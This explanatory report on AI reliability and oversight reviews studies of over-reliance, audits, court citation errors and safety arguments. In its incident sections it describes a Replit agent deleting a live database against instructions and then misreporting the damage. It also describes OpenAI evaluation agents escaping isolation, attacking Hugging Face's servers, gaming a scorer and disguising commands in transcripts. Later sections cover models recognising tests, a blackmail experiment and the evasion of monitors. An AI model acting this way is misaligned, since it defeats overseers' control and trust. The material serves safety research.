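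The explanation raises people's score by 8 points but makes them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrinks from 25 to 20 percentage points. They score higher only because they accept more advice and most of it is right. If the model were right on just half the questions and acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation would lower the score from 62.5 to 60. Someone who accepted all the advice in the table without reading it would score 80, higher than either group.

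A rise in accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge the AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the person and AI working together. They used an AI about as accurate as their participants on three sets of tasks. Its advice improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

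### Making errors cheap to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people over-rely on AI when checking its advice takes more effort than seems worthwhile. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs a person $1, catching every mistake saves an average of 20 cents, so a perfect check is worth at most 20 cents of effort. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it brings the effort of checking below that limit. It should make little difference if the task is already easy, or if reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

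They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the advice was wrong.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, explanations made no notable difference on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 grids, but they reduced over-reliance on 50-by-50 grids. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on the 25-by-25 grids too, so their account predicts the direction of the effect better than the grid size at which it begins. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when people earned more money for a right answer.

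These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but errors in the mazes were easy to spot. Anyone who looks can see that a path crosses a wall, whereas a language model can give a fluent, coherent explanation for a false date without revealing the error.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt them.

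### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these justifications on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and varied whether each one included an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

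| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People given only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

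At these acceptance rates, showing sources with an explanation would produce more correct final answers than showing sources alone if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, and fewer if it were right less often. For a model that is right 90% of the time, about 74% of final answers would be correct with the explanation and about 69% without it. A developer who wanted the most correct answers would therefore include the explanation for such a model, even though users would catch fewer of its errors.

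Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Even the people who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the links were real and mostly accurate. People could do worse with a product that cites irrelevant or invented pages.

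People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One response, for example, put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Making a model's writing more consistent would remove this warning sign without necessarily making the model more accurate.

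Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users, nine of whom thought its justifications at least partly described how it had reached its answer. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected this idea. Tests of faithfulness support their view, since even the reasoning a model writes before answering often omits what influenced the answer.

### What readers infer about confidence

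A model's token probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. In their experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The table uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to compare how well the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

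| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That result is less general, because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of them right. Readers used to better performance would look overconfident on such a set. The AUROC figures don't depend on average confidence, so they are better evidence that the explanations hid useful information.

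In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with words such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Readers had more confidence in answers when the opening words expressed more certainty. They also had more confidence when the explanations were longer, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and its certainty, a difference that could be due to chance.

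Matching the wording to the model's probability improved the calibration and discrimination of readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match, so they didn't test a working system. Matching did not improve the answers readers chose themselves. Most readers had no specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly when a person can check another source or ask someone who knows.

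### Programmers and agents

Experts are better equipped to catch errors, but they also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested that second assumption on 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, yet participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

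More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the last figure is only 8 defects out of 14 because there were just seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that practice at delegating doesn't by itself teach people to check the work.

Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had succeeded. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the task they got right. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A manager might therefore learn more by asking programmers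 what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and the overall success rate was about the same before and after a visible failure.

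Better displays of an agent's work have so far given mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser and lists its steps. They built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether finished tasks were correct, using each display for four tasks.

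Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right ones. When participants found an error, they found it about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met. All these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants.

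Both experiments used tasks that people could review in minutes. An agent that works for hours produces far more to check. If Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning holds, this should increase over-reliance unless the stakes rise too, but neither experiment tested long runs. The results from programmers also don't show how well doctors would catch a model's errors, because doctors often can't run a quick test to check a diagnosis.

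*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that a record of accepted and rejected outputs doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good from bad. An employer could test this by adding known errors to the work under review, as the experiments do.

### A survey of 80,000 users

Surveys cover a much wider range of people and uses than these experiments. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

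Anthropic also counted benefits and harms mentioned anywhere in the interviews. By this broader count, 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 22% said AI helped them make good decisions. About four fifths of those who raised the harm had seen it for themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of better decisions thanks to AI.

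With so many participants, random sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the survey could still be biased. It included only active users of Claude, so it missed people who had stopped using it because of its errors. Claude conducted the interviews, asking about hopes before concerns, and also sorted the answers into categories. People may be less critical of a product that is interviewing them, although Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a complaint about its own kind of product.

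The survey is good evidence that many users have received unreliable answers and care about them. It can't show how often models are wrong or whether users rely on them appropriately, because people can report only the errors they noticed. For example, the programmers who confidently submitted defective code would not have reported a problem.

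## Records from systems in use

Like surveys, other records of models in ordinary use miss errors that nobody noticed, but they cover real users with money, court cases or private data at stake. A laboratory study can count every failure, but researchers rarely know how often people outside the laboratory used a system, how many of its failures they reported, or how well similar people did without it.

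Developers can measure some rates on their own traffic, as Anthropic did for refusals by its classifiers, but outsiders mostly have lists of reported failures. Entry 1,697 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The system may have worked as its maker intended, so the number of entries can't be treated as a count of malfunctions or a failure rate.

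### News answers

An audit avoids the problem of the unknown number of uses by asking publicly used products a fixed list of questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large audit with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

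The broadcasters used the same 30 core questions and could add local ones, according to Search Engine Journal. They collected answers from the free versions of the assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Many broadcasters normally block assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have had better access to sources than usual.

The journalists separated significant problems from minor ones. The table combines figures from the full EBU and BBC report with figures from ASIS International and *Study*, a Sofia Globe news item on the findings.

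| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The 45% figure includes answers that gave no source for a claim or credited it to the wrong outlet, even if the claim was true, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% figure is closer to one, though it also includes outdated information.

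Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. If the four assistants supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on Gemini's results from a few weeks of 2025.

The uncertainty in the 45% figure is larger than the margin of about two percentage points that 3,000 independent answers would give. Twenty-two broadcasters put the same question to four assistants, so one awkward question could affect 88 ratings. Journalists wrote the core questions, and the public may ask easier or harder ones. The raters' employers also had an interest in the result, since the EBU used it to press regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism.

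The assistants seem to have been improving. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers. ASIS International reports 37% for the later study, presumably for the BBC's part alone, since the overall figure was 45%. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. The audit is good evidence about free assistants in mid-2025 but weak evidence about their successors.

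### Invented citations in court

In court records, by contrast, a judge has usually examined each failure, but nobody knows how many filings people wrote with a model's help. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material a model made up, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. It isn't meant to cover all fake citations, many of which no court has discussed.

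The next table shows how the list has grown. The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's own page, and the last from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
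| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list was growing faster at the end of 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's title, but has since grown steadily by about five cases a day. This rate doesn't measure how often people file invented citations, because courts take time to rule and Charlotin can add old decisions when he finds them.

A longer list also doesn't mean that models have become less reliable. If the number of filings written with AI tripled while the share containing invented citations halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by 50%. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers, but because of the same gap in the data, either group could have the higher error rate. The list can't be used to rank models either, because it records the tool only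 as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for 466 of the 587 entries with lawyers.

Counts also depend on what the collector includes. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 British entries by October, including suspected and disputed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau's count includes undisclosed uses of AI that involved no invented citation. In one, a police officer asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, a task the model may have done well.

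An invented citation is a failure of reliability, and it reaches a judge only if the person filing it fails to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Using the same model again added more false material without providing an independent check. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

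Checking whether a cited case exists is easy, but it catches only some errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, which classed 53% as citations to cases that don't exist. Another 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% misquoted judges, so somebody would have to read the decision to catch them. Output from specialised tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents.

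Researchers can get closer to a true rate in scientific publishing, because they can count all the papers as well as those with fabricated references. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two studies from Columbia University. In PubMed, an index of medical and biological research, the share of papers with fabricated references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The other study covered 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, where the share rose less than fourfold, from one in 1,600 to one in 435. These rates don't show how often a model invents a reference, because the studies count all papers, not only those written with AI.

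### A deleted database

An agent can do damage directly, whereas a false citation does none until somebody relies on it. The database deletion that Rabanser and colleagues mention happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored.

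The public account comes from Lemkin, who posted the exchange, and from Replit, whose chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. The agent was unreliable, since it ignored an instruction and then gave a false answer about the damage. Oversight was also poor, because only the wording of a prompt protected the live data. A permission setting would have protected the data however the agent interpreted its instructions. One case is enough to show this, but not to estimate how often agents ignore such instructions.

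### The breach of Hugging Face

A year later, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident is much better documented. OpenAI published its findings, which it summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and let three outside investigators examine the incident. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

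On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of these agents found a way to leave messages for others on an internal server. Over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

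The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to check their method too and tried to find out at Hugging Face how it did so, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

Early accounts explained the agents' actions somewhat differently. In July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most were trying to understand the scorer. A log of the agents' actions would look much the same in either case.

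This was partly a failure of robustness, in the sense used for models under test, because the agents behaved worse under unusual conditions. These included impossible tasks, fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and encouragement from other agents. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

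Oversight failed as well. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what those signs meant. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for its August monitoring system, which may have benefited from hindsight.

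The outside investigation can't settle that point because, as Greenblatt notes in a summary, it didn't cover the effectiveness of the safeguards. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

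An investigator who assumes that an agent's transcript is a neutral record could be misled. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had at some point made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about such tampering concerned the automatic scorer, not people.

### What a clean record can show

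Many systems have no known incident of this kind. How much reassurance that provides depends on the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. If p were any higher than 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. At 95% confidence, a clean record therefore supports

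p < 3/n

and nothing lower. To support a failure rate below one in a million, a system needs about 3 million uses without a failure. If one failure does occur, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

A service with 10,000 uses a day would take 300 days to reach 3 million. If its developer replaces the model every 90 days, each version has 900,000 uses, which support a failure rate below about 3.3 in a million. To pool the versions, the developer would have to assume that no update made failures more common, but an update can change behaviour in unintended ways.

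Changes in how a model is used can affect its failure rate more than changes to the model. Suppose an agent does something harmful on 1% of impossible tasks and never on any others. If one task in 10,000 is impossible, its failure rate is one in a million. If impossible tasks were as common as unsolved tasks are in ExploitGym (22%), the same agent's failure rate would be about 0.22%, or 2,200 times as high.

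A model's failure rate in use also depends on the software around it. After the breach, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. Suppose that 3 million uses of the product without a failure had put its failure rate below one in a million. With a 100-fold difference, the rate without those protections could still be one in 10,000, and a batch of 30,000 agents would then produce three failures on average. The rate could be even higher, since OpenAI's figure is "over 100x".

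The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. At Hugging Face they weren't, because hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading about it on the same message board. If 3 million agents work in 3,000 groups of 1,000, and the members of each group either all behave or all misbehave, the record contains only 3,000 independent trials. That record would support a failure rate below one group in 1,000, and each failure would involve 1,000 agents.

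Finally, a record includes only the failures that people notice. If they detect one in ten, a record of n uses with no reported failures supports only a failure rate below 30/n, so supporting a rate below one in a million takes 30 million uses. The share that people detect is usually unknown. The earliest message that OpenAI's investigation traced dates from 12 May, and the record showed no failures for about two weeks, until OpenAI staff first saw what the agents were doing.

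## Arguments that connect trustworthiness to long-term safety

Even a clean record of past use covers only existing models. Conclusions about much more capable models also need an argument connecting today's measurements to how those models would behave. The main worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Some researchers argue that robustness, explainability and reliability would make misalignment less likely or less harmful, but others have raised serious objections.

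### Training against imperfect checks

The argument for robustness concerns the models that developers use to train and supervise other models:

1. Developers train reward models, monitors and filters on examples, so each of these checks makes errors on some inputs.
2. Training a model against a check rewards any output that scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake.
3. A more capable model can find more of these mistakes.
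4. Therefore, a capable model trained against a check will come to exploit its errors, unless the check is very robust.

Training can exploit a monitor's errors even when testing misses them. Suppose a monitor overlooks one way of cheating, which a model tries once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who reads 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A training run with 10 million attempts would produce it about 100 times and reward it each time, which would make it more common.

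Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the model at every stage would have taken too many labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. They tested two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

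With enough optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score improved. The researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ln(π(x) / π₀(x))]

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer x before and after optimisation, and the average is over answers from the optimised model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning is approximately

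R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The table shows the curve for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
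| 256 | 16 | −1.74 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the model was still improving at a divergence of 256, even though it was already worse than before training.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that true quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls in the same way when models are trained directly on people's preferences. The formula above had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain. It is also hard to predict how much extra preference data would delay the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

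An obvious objection is that developers can stop optimising before the peak, penalise distance from the original model, and keep collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. The experiments also only partly support the claim that capability makes over-optimisation worse. Gao and colleagues optimised two language models, and the larger one did not over-optimise noticeably more than the smaller one.

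However, stopping at the peak requires some measure of true quality. The experimenters had one because they defined the gold score as the truth. Developers have human judgements, which work only where people can tell good output from bad. If models take on work that their reviewers can't evaluate, such as long proofs or large programs, the decline in quality could go unnoticed.

### Why extra layers help less than expected

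Developers also reply that they don't depend on a single check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the same inputs defeat more than one layer. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful inputs, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

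If two checks each miss 10% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of failures get past both checks, halfway between the 1% for independent misses and the 10% for identical ones.

Adding more checks may not help much if some inputs defeat all of them. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful inputs. Half of these are inputs that every check misses, and the checks miss the others independently. Then 5.3% of harmful inputs get past two checks, and 5.0% get past five. If all the misses were independent, only 0.001% would get past five. An attacker who adapts, like those who broke all 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, would concentrate on the 5% that defeat every check.

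There is some reason to expect correlated errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites studies suggesting that models' errors become more alike as models become larger and more capable. The problem may be even greater when a company builds its monitor from the same model it is monitoring. However, the probe in Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards made errors that differed usefully from those of a separate classifier, so developers can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that work in different ways.

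Some layers of defense, such as network isolation, aren't learned models, so an input that fools a classifier isn't especially likely to open a network connection too. OpenAI says it now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It isolates models in virtual machines behind network barriers and has its strongest models try to escape. But a capable agent may find bugs in the isolation software, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that isolation alone was not enough.

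### Good behaviour under test

Robust checks would still be of limited use if a model behaved well only when it expected someone to check. The argument for explainability starts from this possibility:

1. A model with harmful aims could behave well whenever it recognised a test.
2. Its test results would then look like those of a model with good aims.
3. A model would find it harder to disguise its internal computation than its output.
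4. Therefore, developers need to examine a model's internals to find out whether it has harmful aims.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that a model with good aims would pass the tests 99% of the time. If a model with harmful aims would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 0.6%. If a harmful model would recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.6%.

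Recognition also weakens statistical bounds. If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and it recognises a share s of them, only the other tests provide evidence. With n clean results, the 95% bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − s))

If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves safely on those, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 1% in deployment, rather than the 0.1% they would support if it recognised none. Evaluators may not know how many tests the model recognised, because it can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

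Models recognise some tests, and this can affect their behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no blackmail attempts until researchers suppressed the internal signs that it had recognised the scenario as fictional. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track test recognition during training and block a run if recognition reaches set thresholds.

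Tests can also miss failures when the model isn't being deceptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that similarly argued that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Better tests could fix these gaps, but a model that recognised those tests would still be a problem.

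### Amodei and Nanda on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is unreliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, correct it by training and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful models will arrive sooner. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

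Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he objects that the argument holds behavioural tests to a much higher standard than interpretability. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but the tools for reading internals make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Amodei himself reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so a search could miss many of them.

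Nanda doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people. By high reliability, he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He wants developers to combine imperfect methods, and he values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of other safeguards. When safeguards are layered, even a mediocre check can be worth adding if it catches what the others miss.

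In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested a way around the problem of proving that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. A second reader agreed in principle, but wrote that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they cover. Nanda disagreed with the suggestion, at least as researchers now use the word "understand", because an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe. He thought he might accept it under a stricter definition, but worried that many parts that make sense separately could do something unexpected together. His main concern was whether researchers could reach such an understanding at all.

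Another reader argued that a complete search is unnecessary because a nearly aligned model will either help to correct its successors or pretend to. Researchers would then only need to find out whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one generation to the next. This would be easier than proving that deception is absent, but it requires a measure that stays valid as models change, and the reader granted that it depends on further assumptions.

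The evidence so far favours Nanda on reliability. In audits of models with known hidden behaviours, tools that read the models' internals gave little or no advantage on average, and no tool was much use on the hardest cases. These results don't show what better tools could do, and Nanda makes an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he doesn't feel able to predict. His team has nevertheless moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that it can test on specific safety problems (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

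These objections do not defeat Amodei's weaker claim that every advance in interpretability improves people's ability to diagnose models. For example, removing the signs of test recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. This required intervening on one suspected cause, a much smaller task than certifying that a model has no harmful aims.

### Whether reliable systems are safer

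Many of the harms that AI systems cause are mistakes, so greater reliability makes a system safer if it is trying to do the right thing. Greater reliability also makes a system better at carrying out harmful plans. An agent that completes each step of a plan with 99% probability will finish about 37% of plans with 100 independent steps. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%, whether the plan is to repair a company's servers or to break into them.

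One objection is that reliability can make a misaligned system more dangerous, because an unreliable one may fail in ways that expose the problem. Defenders of reliability research can answer that a consistent failure is easier to find in testing than a random one, because it happens every time. That answer works for ordinary faults but is weaker for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The objection matters more if capable models tend to fail by pursuing a wrong aim than if they tend to fail by acting erratically.

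Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent system would pursue its goals with perfect consistency. People are intelligent and often inconsistent, and he suggested that intelligent machines might also be a "hot mess". Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea by dividing models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour over repeated attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

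error-incoherence = variance / error

In the coding experiments, each automatic test of a program counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. With a pass rate of p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the sum of a bias term of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for that test it equals p. An agent that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 90%, and one that always fails has 0.

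The researchers evaluated Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning is partly a result of harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

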